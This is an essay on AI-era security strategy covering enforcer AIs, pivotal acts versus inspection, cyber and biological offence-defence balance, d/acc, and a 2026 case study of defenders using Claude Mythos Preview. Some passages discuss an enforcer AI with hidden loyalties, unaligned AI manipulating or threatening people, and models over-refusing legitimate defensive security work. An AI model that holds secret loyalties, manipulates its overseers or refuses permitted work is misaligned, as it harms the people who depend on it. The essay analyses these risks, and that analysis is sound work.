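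### Whether anyone could trust the enforcer

Today's AI is probably capable enough to help inspectors at declared sites, but it is nowhere near able to carry out a pivotal act.

An enforcer with more power needs to be more trustworthy. A reviewer that can only flag files for a human might waste people's time or miss a violation. A system that can shut down data centres could do far more damage if its goals were wrong, or if someone had given it the kind of secret loyalty that Davidson and colleagues fear could be used in AI-enabled coups. Missing a violation can also be serious. If the reviewer and the model under review come from the same developer, they may share a fault, which might lead the reviewer to approve a model it should reject.

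Rival states would also have to trust the same enforcer. Beijing would see an American model that reads Chinese training code as a spy, and Washington would see a Chinese one the same way. Baker and colleagues suggest using small computing clusters that both sides physically guard and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. Although guards can stop a model from sending secrets home, they can't show that its judgements are honest, so each side would probably want its own reviewer, and somebody would have to settle disagreements between the reviewers.

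### Why denial has to hold first

The enforcer is supposed to make denial reliable, but denial already has to hold while the enforcer is under construction. Let L be the leader's head start over the next developer, A the time needed to make its system trustworthy, and V the time needed to set up inspection around the world. The plan works only if

A + V ≤ L.

Suppose L is eight months, about the American lead over China, A is six months and V is two years. The enforcer would then be ready 22 months too late. If governments have set up the inspections in advance, only A counts, and the enforcer would be ready with two months to spare. Strict chip controls might add two to four months. But nobody knows how long A is, and a theft of the leader's weights would cut L to almost nothing and give the thief the enforcer's capabilities.

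A less ambitious plan partly avoids this circularity. Today's models can already help protect weights and trace smuggled chips. The time gained could be used to build a better enforcer, which would gain more time. This works only if each step gains more time than the next one takes, and building the enforcer is itself dangerous. Yudkowsky would probably not be persuaded, because he thinks restraint by the powerful actors only delays the deadline unless progress in both chips and software stops completely.

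Inspection agreements, chip registers and tamper-resistant hardware are useful with or without a powerful AI to run them. A government that waits for the AI before starting on them will probably have lost its lead by the time they are ready.

### Inspection by agreement or sabotage

Even a capable and trustworthy enforcer needs authority to act. An AI company has no right to search or destroy a competitor's data centre. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch argues that a company does harm merely by planning to shut down its rivals by force. The rivals will race harder and fear for their safety, and the company's own staff will feel pressure to act rashly before somebody stops them.

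Critch objects to AI companies being the ones who plan to use tools that could disable hardware in an emergency, but not to humanity having such tools. A company with alarming new capabilities could instead show them to influential outsiders and help regulators to act. His follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, proposes spreading the change across many people and institutions, which requires more coordination but carries less extreme risk.

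The best argument for acting alone is that agreement may never come. One commenter on *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* thinks a unilateral act is a far easier problem, even allowing for the harms Critch describes. If a reckless project is months from catastrophe and its government refuses inspection, a treaty that takes years to negotiate won't help. Another commenter asks what the team would do after succeeding, since every government on Earth would then consider it an enemy.

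Governments have more authority than companies to enforce the denial, but their enforcement could more easily start a war. Hendrycks and colleagues list options from covert operations that degrade a training run to physical attacks on data centres, and hope the threat alone would deter. Karnofsky accepts military threats and cyberattacks as last resorts. A government whose data centres suddenly fail can't easily tell whether the attacker wants to stop one dangerous model or is preparing a wider attack. If both countries have nuclear weapons, a misunderstanding could kill more people than most of the AI misuse that denial is meant to prevent.

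Inspection by agreement is slower and depends on consent. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, which that state has no right to refuse, but no member has used this power. Scher proposes that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, approve searches for secret AI projects. A state determined to cheat could still expel the inspectors.

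Inspection still has a large advantage over sabotage, because it keeps producing information, whereas the bombing of Iran's nuclear sites left outsiders knowing less. Sabotage seems defensible only when a catastrophe is close, inspection has failed and the attacker knows where all the important hardware is. The last condition is the hardest to meet, because a government can't inspect or sabotage a data centre it can't find.

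## What it means to outmatch an attacker's AI

If a hidden data centre produces an unrestricted AI, or a gang downloads one, defenders will have to beat it, most obviously by having better AI than the attacker. "Better" can mean at least three things, which protect a hospital to very different degrees.

### Three ways to be ahead

A defender may have a *more capable model*, which solves problems the attacker's model can't. It may have *more resources*, and so run, say, a thousand copies of its model against the attacker's ten. Or it may have a *better position*, because it owns the systems under attack, can act first and has the law on its side.

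A more capable model does little for a defender who can't act on its findings. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi et al., 2026) cites a campaign that year against PaperCut, a program for managing printers. The attacker reportedly used hundreds of AI agents, which took control of their first real system in under four hours and compromised at least 440 installations in 48 countries. The flaws were already public, so the victims needed to fix them faster, and a better model for finding flaws would not have saved them.

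A better model does little for defenders who cannot use it. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) discusses organisations with little money and old systems, which face stronger attackers but cannot adopt AI defences. A whole country can be in the same position if high prices or another state's export rules cut it off from the best models.

More copies help most when the work divides easily, but the defender usually has more work to do. Suppose a thorough AI search of one computer system costs $10,000. A hospital group with 200 different systems would pay $2 million to search them all, while the gang can pick one and pay $10,000. In *Tipping the Scales*, a report for the think tank CNAS, Withers (2025) expects this problem to grow if the best results keep requiring long and expensive computation. However, many hospitals run the same programs, so a software company can search once and send everybody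 the repair. The gang's cost advantage is therefore greatest against software that only one hospital group uses.

Defenders have some advantages in their position. A hospital can read its own logs, rearrange its network and share what it learns with other hospitals, while criminals have to work in secret. But the attacker chooses the time and the target, and AI may take away a common way of detecting intruders. Intruders have usually had to send instructions to their software inside a network, and Withers notes that defenders often catch them by spotting this traffic. An AI that can plan the whole attack from inside the network needs far fewer instructions.

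*Certifying Ghosts* (2026) cites a test in which AI agents attacked and defended in 23 contests. The defenders patched 54.3% of the flaws, while the attackers got into 28.3% of their targets. When the defenders also had to keep their systems running and prevent every intrusion, the difference was no longer statistically significant. *Certifying Ghosts* calls this an equilibrium, but 23 contests are too few to show that the sides were equal. The stricter standard is the one that matters to a hospital, because it has to keep its scanners running while it protects them.

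### Whether defenders can copy any strategy

Even a defender who is ahead in all three ways could lose if the attacker had a strategy that the defender could not use. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) considers this possibility in a world where people with aligned AI control most resources and unaligned AI controls a few. He assumes that for any strategy the unaligned AI could use to gain influence, a group of people of similar size has an equivalent one. The influence has to be flexible, like money or computing power, so that people can decide later what to do with it.

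Suppose that unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and that 99 groups of people, each as strong as the AI, control the rest. If every group can do whatever the AI does equally well, the AI and each group should expect to end up with about 1%. This is called a strategy-stealing argument, after a proof in game theory. In noughts and crosses, the second player can't have a winning strategy, because the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy, and an extra move never hurts.

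The assumption concerns influence over the long-term future, and the majority could keep 99% of it while suffering terrible attacks. Christiano treats it as a plausible default and lists ways it could fail. The main ones are these:

- People may be unable to build capable AI that is also aligned. It is easier to train an AI for a goal that is simple to check, such as making money, than for everything its owners care about.
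- Simple goals may also make it easier to run institutions and to cooperate.
- People have to stay alive, while an AI needs only working machines. A majority of humans gains nothing by copying a plan to release a pathogen.
- An unaligned AI may manipulate the people who control most of the resources.
- It may threaten to destroy things that the majority values. The argument from equal shares works only if one side's loss is always the other's gain, and in a war that ruins everything both sides lose.
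- Many people care more about the present than about the distant future, and may not compete for influence over it at all.

Safety restrictions make some of these failures worse. An AI that is forbidden to deceive people can't answer a campaign of lies with its own, and one that must wait for human approval may cooperate with other systems more slowly than its opponents do. A ban on threats also removes an option, though probably not a very useful one, since a government can hardly save a city by threatening to destroy it. Restrictions don't affect how fragile human bodies are. If alignment is difficult, they may even help the majority, because they limit the damage from a system whose goals are slightly wrong.

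The hardest case is an AI that defers to its user. In the comments on Christiano's post, Wei Dai objected that such a system would also go along with the user's mistakes, and so lose to one that pursued its goals without deferring to anybody. Christiano replied that the user would ask the AI to make money and keep the user in control of the profits, rather than give it a narrow order such as starting a car company. This is a good answer for an AI that chooses its own methods and accepts correction, but it is less convincing for one that has to ask permission before every step.

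### What refusals cost

Restrictions on today's models have already hindered defenders. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) collected 2,390 legitimate requests that students had sent to AI models while defending live systems in an American college competition. The models refused or evaded 12.2% of the requests, including 34.3% of those for analysing malicious software and 43.8% of those for *hardening* (changing a system's settings to make it harder to attack). Students who said they had permission were refused more often (21.8%, against 11.6% for the others), perhaps because attackers often make the same claim.

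A person whose question is refused can rephrase it, but an AI agent working alone may just fail. If an agent needed ten answers and each had an independent 12.2% chance of refusal, it would get all ten only 27% of the time. The exact rates are probably out of date because Campbell and colleagues tested models from 2024, but Hugging Face ran into the same problem in July 2026.

Most of this burden seems avoidable if companies lift some safeguards for customers whose identity they have checked, as Hendrycks and colleagues suggest. Restrictions that slow the defender's every action would be a much greater burden, since an intruder's AI can act without approval.

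### When more effort helps the attacker

Attackers and defenders will both use AI to look for flaws. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) ask who gains when both sides increase their efforts.

Suppose that a program has N flaws. The attacker puts in enough effort to find A of them, and the defender enough to find D. Each side finds a random set, and the defender repairs whatever it finds. The attacker is left with the flaws that it found and the defender missed, also called *zero days*. If neither A nor D is larger than N, their expected number is

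A × (N − D)/N.

For a program with ten flaws, this gives:

| Flaws the attacker finds | Zero days if the defender makes the same effort | Zero days if the defender makes twice the effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

When both sides put in equal effort, the attacker gains at first because they mostly find different flaws. Later, the defender has found nearly all the flaws, and the attacker has none left to use. The value of a lead also depends on how far the search has gone. Doubling the defender's effort hardly helps when the attacker finds one flaw, but it solves the problem when the attacker finds five.

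The main dispute is over whether defenders can ever find nearly all the flaws. Withers thinks complex software has an effectively inexhaustible supply of flaws. If a hospital's network has 1,000 flaws and each side finds ten, the attacker gets 9.9 zero days on average. If the defender finds twenty instead, the attacker still gets 9.8. But a small program that changes rarely may have few enough flaws for AI to find them all. Defenders can also reduce the number of flaws, and Bengio and colleagues mention proposals to have AI rewrite large programs more securely.

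The formula also assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. If both use similar AI, they will tend to find the same flaws, which Garfinkel and Dafoe show would favour the defender. This overlap seems fairly likely when criminals use last year's open models and defenders use newer versions of much the same models.

Garfinkel and Dafoe expect the same pattern wherever full coverage of a weak point protects it and the defender can eventually cover every weak point. They don't expect it for missile defence. If each interceptor has an 80% chance of stopping its missile, ten missiles against ten interceptors produce two hits on average, and a hundred against a hundred produce twenty. When both sides spend more, more missiles hit, because interceptors interfere with each other before there are enough of them to provide full coverage.

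### Finding flaws faster than anyone can fix them

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula, defenders repair a flaw as soon as they find it. Cosandal and colleagues model what happens when flaws have to wait for repair and attract more attackers in the meantime. Let *d* be the rate at which the defender discovers each flaw, *r* the rate at which it can make repairs, *f* the rate at which new flaws appear, and *g* the rate at which the group of attackers around a flaw grows. The average number of successful attacks per flaw stays finite only if

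d > g and r − f > g.

Otherwise a few flaws stay open so long, and attract so many attackers, that the average has no limit. The number of real attackers is finite, and the average also stays finite in a version of the model where attackers gradually lose interest. Still, the two conditions explain why a better AI model for finding flaws may not be enough. If the repair team can't keep up, faster discovery only makes its queue longer. Cosandal and colleagues find that, for a fixed total of *d* and *r*, the best split makes *d* equal to the spare repair capacity, *r − f*.

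They also find that AI can leave defenders worse off even if it speeds up both sides equally. Suppose each attacker attracts newcomers at a rate of 3 a week and leaves at a rate of 2, so that *g* is 1, and the defender's discovery rate, *d*, is 1.5. If AI doubles the rates of attraction and discovery but doesn't change the rate of leaving, *g* rises to 4 and *d* only to 3, so the defender falls behind.

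### Why a permanent lead doesn't stop a fixed danger

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes how a leader can stay ahead forever while everyone else still acquires a dangerous capability. The cost of reaching a given level of performance falls over time, which the paper calls the *access effect*. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Any given budget also buys better performance over time, which the paper calls the *performance effect*, and the leader benefits from this too.

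Suppose capability X costs $1 billion to train today, and the cost falls tenfold every year. A leading developer that spends $1 billion on training has X now, a smaller company that spends $10 million gets it in two years, and an individual who spends $10,000 gets it in five. By then, the leader's $1 billion buys training that would cost $100 trillion today. The individual has X even though the leader's budget is still 100,000 times larger.

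The leader's advantage still matters where AI systems compete directly. Pilz and colleagues point out that in zero-sum competition, such as high-speed trading, even a slight advantage can bring a large reward. But a lead does not by itself protect against an attacker whose AI can design a pathogen, just as a newer model does not make an old stolen one harmless.

The example leaves out rising budgets, secret methods and open releases. Leaders may also waste part of their head start. Developers don't always notice a dangerous capability before release, and defenders can't prepare for it until someone does.

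### Software flaws and pathogens

In software, a defender can remove a weakness before an attack. If the defender's AI finds a flaw in a hospital records system, the software company can write a repair and copy it for almost nothing. Every hospital that installs the repair is then safe from that flaw, however capable the attacker's AI becomes.

Defenders can still be slow to install their AI. Bengio and colleagues note that AI tools have no standard methods of quality assurance, which makes them hard to adopt where reliability is essential. Attackers don't have this problem. A gang may not care if its AI crashes a hospital's ventilator, but the hospital can't risk its own AI doing so.

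A biological attack exploits weaknesses in the human body, which defenders cannot fix quickly. Governments can vaccinate people or stockpile vaccine against a known pathogen, but they usually have to identify a new one before they can prepare a vaccine for it. Scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Moderna settled on the design of its vaccine within days. Regulators authorised the first vaccines tested in large Western trials that December. If a better AI had cut the design work to an hour, the vaccine would have arrived a few days earlier at most, because testing and manufacturing took nearly all the time.

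These delays are harmful because infections multiply. If 100 people are infected and the number doubles every week, there will be about 14,000 infections after 50 days and 2 million after 100. Real epidemics slow down as people avoid each other or become immune, but a defender still gains far more from halving the whole response time than from designing a slightly better vaccine.

AI could speed up some of the slower steps, and it has already sped up the underlying science. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) calculate that at the pace of progress between 1994 and 2016, predictions of protein structure would not have matched the accuracy of Google DeepMind's AlphaFold until the 2070s. But attackers can use such advances too. Generous and colleagues, two of whom work at Los Alamos National Laboratory, discuss a distributed system for producing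 countermeasures quickly and say it is unclear how well this would work.

Pilz and colleagues suspect that biotechnology may greatly favour the attacker. They write that even a very capable protein model may not make it easy to find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model. Garfinkel and Dafoe left pathogens to future work, but their conditions also suggest an advantage for the attacker, since nobody can prepare a separate vaccine for every possible pathogen. The defender's best advantages are probably outside AI, in measures such as screening DNA orders and cleaning indoor air, which works against many airborne pathogens. An attacker also has to make the pathogen, which is much harder than copying a file.

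### How large a lead has to be

Against flaws that defenders can repair in advance, a lead is long enough if

F + R ≤ L,

where F is the time needed to find nearly all the flaws that the attacker's AI will find, R is the time needed to repair them everywhere, and L is the time between the defender's first use of a capability and the attacker's. With a lead of four months, a hospital that needs three weeks to search and two months to repair has about five weeks to spare. But it has to repeat the work for each new generation of models, because the next one may find flaws that this one missed.

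In a live contest, such as a bank's AI pursuing an intruder, the defender needs a lasting lead. Always using the newest model gives a bank a lead of a few months, which may be enough if the model reliably detects intruders before they reach anything valuable, and if the bank can afford enough copies and lets them act quickly.

For a new pathogen, the length of a defender's lead in AI matters much less, because most of the response begins only after the attack and has to finish before the harm becomes intolerable. A government could be five years ahead and still fail if it needed eleven months to test and produce a vaccine. Its lead would help only if it had used those years to make the response faster or to build protection that works against any pathogen.

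A lead may also be too small when a single success is catastrophic and attackers can try many times. If a defence stops 99.9% of attempts, the chance that it stops all of a thousand independent attempts is only 37%. Fogelson and colleagues calculate, from a common estimate of how training reduces mistakes, that halving a model's error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute. If that also held for defence, a developer with 90 times the attacker's compute might stop 99.95% of attempts, which would raise the chance of stopping all thousand to 61%.

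Pilz and colleagues want governments to look for capabilities that strongly favour attackers and to be ready to restrict their spread. The best time to restrict them is soon after they appear, while only a few large developers have them.

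## Strengthening defences first: differential technology development and d/acc

Supporters of defences outside AI, such as clean indoor air and DNA screening, want to change the order in which technologies arrive so that protective ones come before dangerous ones.

### From Bostrom to d/acc

Bostrom named this idea *differential technological development* in *Existential Risks* (2002). He thought it was probably impossible to stop a technology with large commercial potential, because the world has many independent powers and limited surveillance. But governments and funders can influence how fast each technology develops, and perhaps which comes first. Bostrom proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of others. In biology, that would mean promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons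 for as long as possible.

Denial is a large part of Bostrom's version. He imagines that a laboratory has built a machine that can make almost anything atom by atom, and that a self-copying robot able to destroy the biosphere is much easier to build than a defence against it. He writes that the only option is to stop the machine from spreading until countermeasures are in place, if necessary by attacking a country that refuses to cooperate.

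Twenty years later, Jonas Sandbrink, Hamish Hobbs and colleagues turned the idea into advice for research funders and regulators in *Differential technology development* (2022). Besides defensive technologies, they recommend advancing safety technologies, which make a risky technology less dangerous, and substitutes, which provide the same benefit with less risk, as solar power does for coal. This strategy requires foreseeing what a technology will do and being able to change when it arrives, and they conclude that both are sometimes possible. They also think the principle can still help after a harmful technology has spread widely, which is encouraging for a world with open-weight models. The later, peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), also considers halting some technologies rather than only delaying them.

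Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, is much more reluctant to slow anything down. In *My techno-optimism* (2023) he called his philosophy *d/acc*, where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. He mainly adds that defence should not depend on a central controller. He argues that Switzerland can give its cantons so much power partly because its mountains make it hard to invade, and he wants technology to give everyone similar protection. He disagrees here with Bostrom, who in 2002 listed surveillance among the technologies most worth promoting, and he cites Bostrom's "freedom tag" as an example of what d/acc is meant to avoid.

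Buterin conceded in a second essay, *d/acc* (2025), that he had offered no specific strategy for slowing down dangerous technology. The criticism he found most compelling came from people in AI safety, who said that building good defences would be fine if there were fifty years to do it, but that human-level AI might be only three years away. He replied with two proposals. The first is to make people legally liable for harm that AI causes. The second, if liability isn't enough, is to be able to cut the world's available compute by 90% to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment. To make this possible, industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies signed an approval every week. Each approval would cover every chip in the world, so no government could exempt its own army.

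The formula for catching up gives a rough estimate of the delay such a cut would cause. If the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold every year, better methods make up for a 90% cut in one year and a 99% cut in two. If it falls threefold every year, they take about two and four years. The delay might be longer in practice, because research on better methods also needs compute. But the pause would not stop a gang from running a downloaded model on old chips that lack the new mechanism. Buterin calls both proposals stopgaps, because a laptop five years from now can probably do what takes a supercomputer today.

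### Avoid, defend and remedy

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) offers a framework for finding defences against a capability that has already spread. It divides the path to harm into five steps: somebody develops a capability, it spreads, somebody uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Denial acts on the first two steps. *Avoidance* makes the dangerous use less likely, *defence* keeps it from succeeding, and *remedy* limits the damage if it succeeds.

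Their running example is a criminal who uses AI to write *spear phishing* messages, which are tailored to trick a particular person. The criminal wants to break into an arms manufacturer's computers and sell the data to a foreign state.

- **Avoid.** The manufacturer makes its employees' names and contact details hard to find, and the government makes a credible threat of punishment.
- **Defend.** The manufacturer trains its staff to recognise such messages and installs software that warns of them. Only a few people can open the most sensitive files, and only with a colleague's approval.
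- **Remedy.** The manufacturer keeps some false documents among the real ones, so the buyer cannot rely on what it has bought. The government gives employees reasons not to work for the foreign state, because stolen plans are often hard to use without people who know the unwritten details.

These measures work equally well whether a person or an AI wrote the message, and they don't restrict honest users of AI. But they suit some dangers better than others. Threats of punishment have little effect on a gang that expects to stay anonymous, and no remedy can bring back people who died in a pandemic.

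Bernardi's *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* points to cars as a precedent. Road deaths started to fall around 1970 even though the number of cars kept growing, partly because of seat belts, airbags, speed limits and changing attitudes to drink-driving. But people had been dying in car accidents for more than half a century before this decline began.

### Four programmes

*Formal verification* means proving mathematically that a program does what its specification says for every possible input, not just the ones somebody tests. The best-known example is seL4, the small core program of an operating system, which controls what other programs can access. The main proof, finished in 2009, covered some 8,700 lines of code and took about 20 person-years. In a later American military test, hackers who already controlled one part of a helicopter's computer could not get past seL4 to the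 flight controls.

At the rate of the seL4 project, verifying a hospital system with ten million lines of code would take about 23,000 person-years. AI that writes proofs should make this take far less work, because a simple program can check each proof, so nobody has to trust the AI. People would still have to specify what a hospital system is supposed to do, which may be harder than it sounds. A less ambitious measure is to translate old programs into a language that rules out common memory errors. Bengio and colleagues describe TRACTOR, a research programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA that aims to automate this translation from C, an old and error-prone language, to Rust.

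*DNA synthesis screening* makes it harder to buy the ingredients of a pathogen. Companies that make DNA to order compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. In Bernardi's scheme this is avoidance, but it is also a form of denial that targets a physical ingredient instead of AI. Free screening software exists, so the main cost is paying experts to review suspicious orders. Many large suppliers have screened voluntarily since 2009, but dangerous orders can still get through. In a test MIT researchers described in 2024, 36 of 38 suppliers shipped disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. American rules issued that year required federally funded scientists to buy only from companies that screen, and in May 2025 the Trump administration ordered those rules rewritten.

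Far-ultraviolet light, with a wavelength of about 222 nanometres, damages microbes in the air but barely gets through the dead outer layer of human skin. Lamps cost several hundred to a few thousand dollars each and produce some ozone. In a 2022 experiment in a room-sized chamber, the light reduced airborne bacteria by about 98%. There is much less evidence from occupied buildings. A 2025 trial of germicidal ultraviolet devices in Australian care homes found at most a modest fall in respiratory infections.

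Air filters are cheaper and better understood. A household fan with four or five filters taped around it costs about $100 and can clean the air in a 50-square-metre room roughly four times an hour. Putting one in every 50 square metres of commercial floor space in the United States would cost about $18 billion, not counting electricity and replacement filters.

Air cleaning doesn't have to be perfect to stop an epidemic. Suppose each infected person would normally infect *R* others, air cleaning prevents a share *a* of those infections, and other measures prevent a share *b* of the rest. The epidemic shrinks if

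R(1 − a)(1 − b) < 1.

If *R* is 3, *a* is 50% and *b* is 40%, the result is 0.9, so the disease dies out. Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042 that ends this way. Filters are everywhere, pocket devices detect the virus in the air, and 60% of people put on a mask when their device beeps, without a government order.

*Pathogen surveillance* helps people take such measures sooner. Laboratories can test sewage for known diseases, or read all the genetic material in it and look for any sequence that is quickly becoming more common. The second method is newer and less widespread, but it can detect a virus nobody has seen before. If infections double every week, detecting an outbreak when 0.1% of people have caught the disease instead of 1% gives people more than three extra weeks to respond. The American sewage-monitoring network cost about $125 million a year in 2025, when the Trump administration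 proposed cutting its budget to $25 million.

### Telling defence from attack

The approach assumes that people can tell protective technologies from dangerous ones. This is easy with air filters, which are useless as weapons, but hard with an AI that finds software flaws. Bengio and colleagues cite a study suggesting that AI may add to the attacker's advantage in biology, so AI tools built for biodefence could help attackers. Research can be just as hard to classify. Buterin notes that the Covid pandemic may have come from government-funded experiments that made viruses more dangerous in order to study them.

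Even Bostrom's list shows how uncertain these judgements are. In 2002 he wanted superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, to arrive early because it could help against other dangers such as nanotechnology. Many people who now worry about AI would put superintelligence first among the technologies to delay.

The essay *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* reportedly raises this problem, along with the worry that whoever steers technology will have motives besides making the world better. A commenter found these weak reasons for giving up on steering altogether. Buterin replies that "defence", like "freedom", is a useful principle even though people disagree about edge cases.

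Buterin's reply works better for choosing what to speed up than for choosing what to slow down. A funder can start with air filters and skip the doubtful cases, and a mistake wastes some money, whereas a regulator who wrongly delays a technology may keep a cure from people who need it. Slowing down only clearly dangerous work, such as developing biological weapons, avoids most such mistakes, but general-purpose AI is far from a clear case.

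### Money and time

The second assumption is that somebody will pay for the defences and install them soon enough. Few people have a reason to pay, because the benefits are spread so widely. For example, a shop that cleans its air mostly protects its customers and the people they would otherwise have infected, and those other people never learn that the shop protected them.

Funding so far is small. According to Bengio and colleagues, the UK's AI Security Institute has offered grants totalling up to £4 million for protecting societal systems, and Microsoft and OpenAI set up a $2 million resilience fund. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, but AI resilience is only one of several causes that money is for. By comparison, Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project, involves pledges of $500 billion over four years, or about $125 billion a year, which is a thousand times what the American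 sewage network cost.

Buterin would make the owners of hacked equipment liable for the catastrophic harm an AI does with it. That would give a hospital chain a strong reason to secure its computers, though a small hospital might be unable to afford either the security or the damages. He also wants better ways to fund *public goods*, projects that benefit many people but have no obvious customers. In his latest proposal, *deep funding*, jurors compare small numbers of projects and AI models extend their judgements to thousands of others.

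*Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* argues that goodwill may not be enough. On its account, d/acc relies on people building only technologies that meet its criteria, and on a culture that keeps rewarding them for it, perhaps for centuries, but incentives often shape culture.

In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a RAND paper, Jackson (2026) appeals to self-interest instead. He expects some damaging AI accidents in complex systems, however careful people are. A country that recovers from them cheaply could gain more from AI in the long run than one that developed it first. This is a good argument to put to a finance ministry, but it doesn't help the shop owner.

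Even with enough money, some programmes would take much longer than others. A school can buy filters this month, but replacing the software in a country's hospitals and power stations could take decades without much better tools. Bernardi and colleagues therefore want AI companies to release their most capable systems in stages, which would lengthen what Toner calls the adaptation buffer.

### Attacks nobody has imagined

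A defence that has to recognise an attack can fail when the attack is new. In 2025, Microsoft researchers reported that AI could redesign toxic proteins so that DNA screening software no longer recognised them. Even after its makers improved it, the software missed about 3% of the designs most likely to work.

Filters avoid this weakness because they remove particles of a given size whatever the particles contain. Formal proofs also cover attacks that nobody has thought of, as long as their assumptions hold, but they don't cover a flaw in the processor or an employee who gives away a password. Filters have gaps too, since clean air would not stop a disease that spreads through food or one that kills crops.

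Buterin is optimistic partly because, he writes, newer technology has fixed problems that older technology caused, such as smog and damage to the ozone layer. But London's smog killed thousands of people in 1952 before Parliament passed the Clean Air Act. Learning from disasters works when the first one leaves most people alive and able to respond. Protection against an engineered pandemic has to be in place before the first attack, so somebody must pay for it before anyone has seen one.

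### What still depends on delay

Once these defences are in place, permanent denial is less necessary. If the air in most buildings is clean enough to stop an engineered virus from spreading, a government has less reason to monitor everybody's graphics cards for a model that could design such a virus.

Until then, only delay can give the defences the time they need. If a government needs ten years to fit out its buildings and novices get the capability in three, people are exposed for seven years. An extra two years of denial shortens that to five, but if the government responds by postponing the work by two years, they are still exposed for seven.

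Bostrom's self-copying robots are a harder case, because attackers can build them long before anyone has a defence. Bostrom hoped that restrictions on them could also be temporary, but the restrictions can end only when somebody invents a countermeasure. If an AI capability poses the same problem, funding the search for a defence is still worthwhile, but until that search succeeds, protection depends on how long defenders can keep the capability from attackers.

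## How cyber defenders used a temporary lead in 2026

From April to August 2026, a small group of organisations could use an AI model that was better at attacking software than anything a criminal could download. Anthropic had built the model and chosen not to release it publicly. The episode is close to a natural experiment in temporarily denying attackers a stronger model, but it has no control group, since nobody knows how many attacks would have followed if Anthropic had put the model on sale in April.

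Anthropic announced the model, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April. It could build *exploits* (working methods of using a flaw to break into a system) without human help. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a study published by Anthropic, calls it the first model that could do this at a sophisticated level. Anthropic expected other developers to catch up, so it started Project Glasswing, which gave the model to about 50 partners that build or maintain important software, such as Cloudflare and Cisco. The partners could then look for flaws in their own software before attackers had a similar model. The programme later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association.

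### How long the head start lasted

Z.AI announced its open-weight model GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks. Anyone could download them from about 28 August, 143 days after Anthropic's announcement. This delay of nearly five months is within the four to seven months that AISI had measured for earlier open models.

GLM-5.3 was close to Mythos Preview in capability but perhaps slightly weaker. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the model built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, a difference that could easily be chance. GLM-5.3 also scored five points lower on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, so attackers may have had to wait a little longer for help with the hardest work.

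Most defenders had far less than 143 days. In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class with safeguards against misuse, and Claude Mythos 5, a version for vetted users with some of those safeguards lifted. A government order then made both unavailable for part of that month.

| Defenders | Start of uninterrupted access | Days until GLM-5.3's weights came out |
|---|---|---|
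| First Glasswing partners, using Mythos Preview | 7 April | 143 |
| The public, using Fable 5 | About 1 July | 58 |
| Z.AI's security partners, using GLM-5.3 | 14 August | 14 |

The head start may have been even shorter, because other tools could also find some of the flaws. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) points out that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without a model like Mythos, and the security company Aisle claimed to outperform Mythos in several tests. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do.

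The evidence that Mythos Preview was ahead is stronger for carrying out whole attacks, since it was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated multi-step attacks. So 143 days seems about right as a head start in combining flaws into an attack, but too long for finding them.

### Ten thousand flaws and a queue for repairs

By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical, and thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Several partners said they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before.

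The best-documented repairs are those to the Firefox browser. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in April 2026, more than in all of 2025. Mozilla had fixed 20 to 30 a month through 2025 and 60 to 70 in each of February and March 2026.

In April, Firefox 150 alone included fixes for 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found. Mozilla rated 180 of those flaws high in severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Some were 15 or 20 years old. The rest of the month's fixes came from outside reports, other AI models, older methods and further Mythos Preview findings.

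The new model accounts for only part of the increase in fixes. Mozilla had also greatly improved the software that directs its models, tests their findings and discards false alarms. The number of fixes had already more than doubled while Mozilla was using an older public model, Claude Opus 4.6. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort, a number few organisations could match.

Anthropic also scanned over 1,000 *open-source* projects, whose code is public and which often depend on volunteers. Repairs went much more slowly there. The model reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had checked 1,752 of those rated high or critical. About 91% of the checked flaws were real, and 62% were confirmed as high or critical, which suggests that the scan had found nearly 3,900 serious flaws.

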